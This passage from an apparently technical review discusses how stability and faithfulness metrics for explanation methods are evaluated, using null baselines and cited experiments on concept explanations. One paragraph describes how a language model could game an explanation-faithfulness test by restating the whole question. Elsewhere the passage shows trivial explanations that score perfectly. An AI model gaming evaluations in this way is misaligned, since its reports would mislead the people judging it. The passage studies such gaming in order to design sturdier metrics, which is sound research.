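Conti and colleagues first tested k-stability on synthetic data with known feature importances. When they fitted more features into the same range of importances, k-stability fell, as it should. They then compared SHAP, LIME and DiCE with a random baseline on four real datasets. With a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. DiCE, which scores features using altered inputs that change the prediction, only tied with the random baseline in 96% of cases on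 one dataset and 82% on another.

These two measures complement each other. If a method uses random sampling, the noise version of ERI also includes rerun variation. Separability cannot detect a method that is too sensitive to tiny input changes. A method that returned the attributions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for every applicant would have perfect separability.

### Gameable metrics

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, precisely define a metric that an uninformative explanation can satisfy. They study the reasons language models give for their answers. One existing test inserts a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the word. A model could pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that mentions every word whether or not it affected the answer.

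A metric is α-gameable if a model can score α even when what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affects its answers. The word test is 1-gameable, because a model can get a perfect score by repeating the question in its explanation. A version that uses the correlation between mentions and effects is at most 0-gameable, because a model can't get a positive correlation by mentioning everything.

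The same idea works for stability if we ask what an explanation could score without depending on the model's behaviour. Any such score is a null baseline. The table applies this to four explanations that ignore the model:

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity (0 is best) | Equivariance to shifts (1 is best) | MeGe (1 is best) | Changes when weights are random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
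| A round blob in the centre | 0 | Below 1 | 1 | No |
| An edge detector | Near 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| New random numbers each time | About 1.41 | About 0 | Well below 1 | Yes |

The constant explanation gets a perfect score in every stability column. A null baseline is most useful when it scores clearly below the maximum, as it may for 3D-C on cars photographed from all sides, because a real method can then score higher.

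The first three explanations fail the weight randomisation test, but random numbers pass it because they change every time. Requiring an explanation to pass both kinds of test rules out all four.

A more elaborate trick that would still succeed is to show one fixed picture for each predicted class, such as the same panda-shaped blob for every photograph that the network classifies as a panda. The picture stays the same under faint noise and changes when random weights change the prediction. The method even gets perfect MeGe and ReCo scores, because two networks get the same picture exactly when they predict the same class. But the picture gives no information about which pixels led to the prediction.

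Researchers can also influence the scores through the settings they choose. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that evaluation methods often have many settings and no known correct explanation to check them against. For a stability metric, fixing the noise radius before seeing any results helps limit this influence.

### Checking the faithfulness score as well

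A working faithfulness score should catch the panda-shaped blob, but Kumar and Ahuja found in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that several scores for concept explanations don't work.

One way to measure faithfulness is to rebuild the model's output from the explanation and see how close the result is. Kumar and Ahuja tested three such measures on a ResNet-50 classifier. They began with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's own final layer. They then randomised the importance of each concept, and finally the concepts too. The scores should get worse at each step. The table shows how often the rebuilt output had the same top class as the model:

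| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9% | 9% | 98% |
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| SURF, their own measure | 100% | 97.5% | 1% |

ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network to help rebuild the output, and it scored far better with random concepts than with the perfect ones. ICE's measure does not use the concepts' importances, so randomising them did not change its score. SURF simply adds up the concepts, weighted by their importance.

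Even with SURF, the share of matching top classes barely fell when the importances were random, so Kumar and Ahuja also measure the error over all class probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. That error rose from 0 to 0.86 with random importances and to 0.88 with everything random.

SURF has an advantage in this test because the perfect explanation is a linear layer and SURF rebuilds the output linearly. SURF also works only on a model's final layer. Still, the other two measures failed in ways that a good measure should not.

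Kumar and Ahuja also distrust the popular test of deleting important concepts and measuring how much the model's performance falls. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can produce internal values unlike any the model has processed before, so the fall in performance may be a poor measure of the concept's importance.

When SURF was used to compare existing concept methods on photographs of objects, the probability error was 0.88 for CRAFT, 0.63 for ICE and 0.43 for MCD. A sparse autoencoder did best, with 0.20. The 3D-C comparison also includes CRAFT, ICE and MCD, and MCD scored well below the other two on Pascal3D+. MCD was therefore less consistent than CRAFT and ICE but more faithful. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so this is only weak evidence that consistency and faithfulness conflict. Computing 3D-C and SURF for the same concepts in the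 same network would be a much better test.
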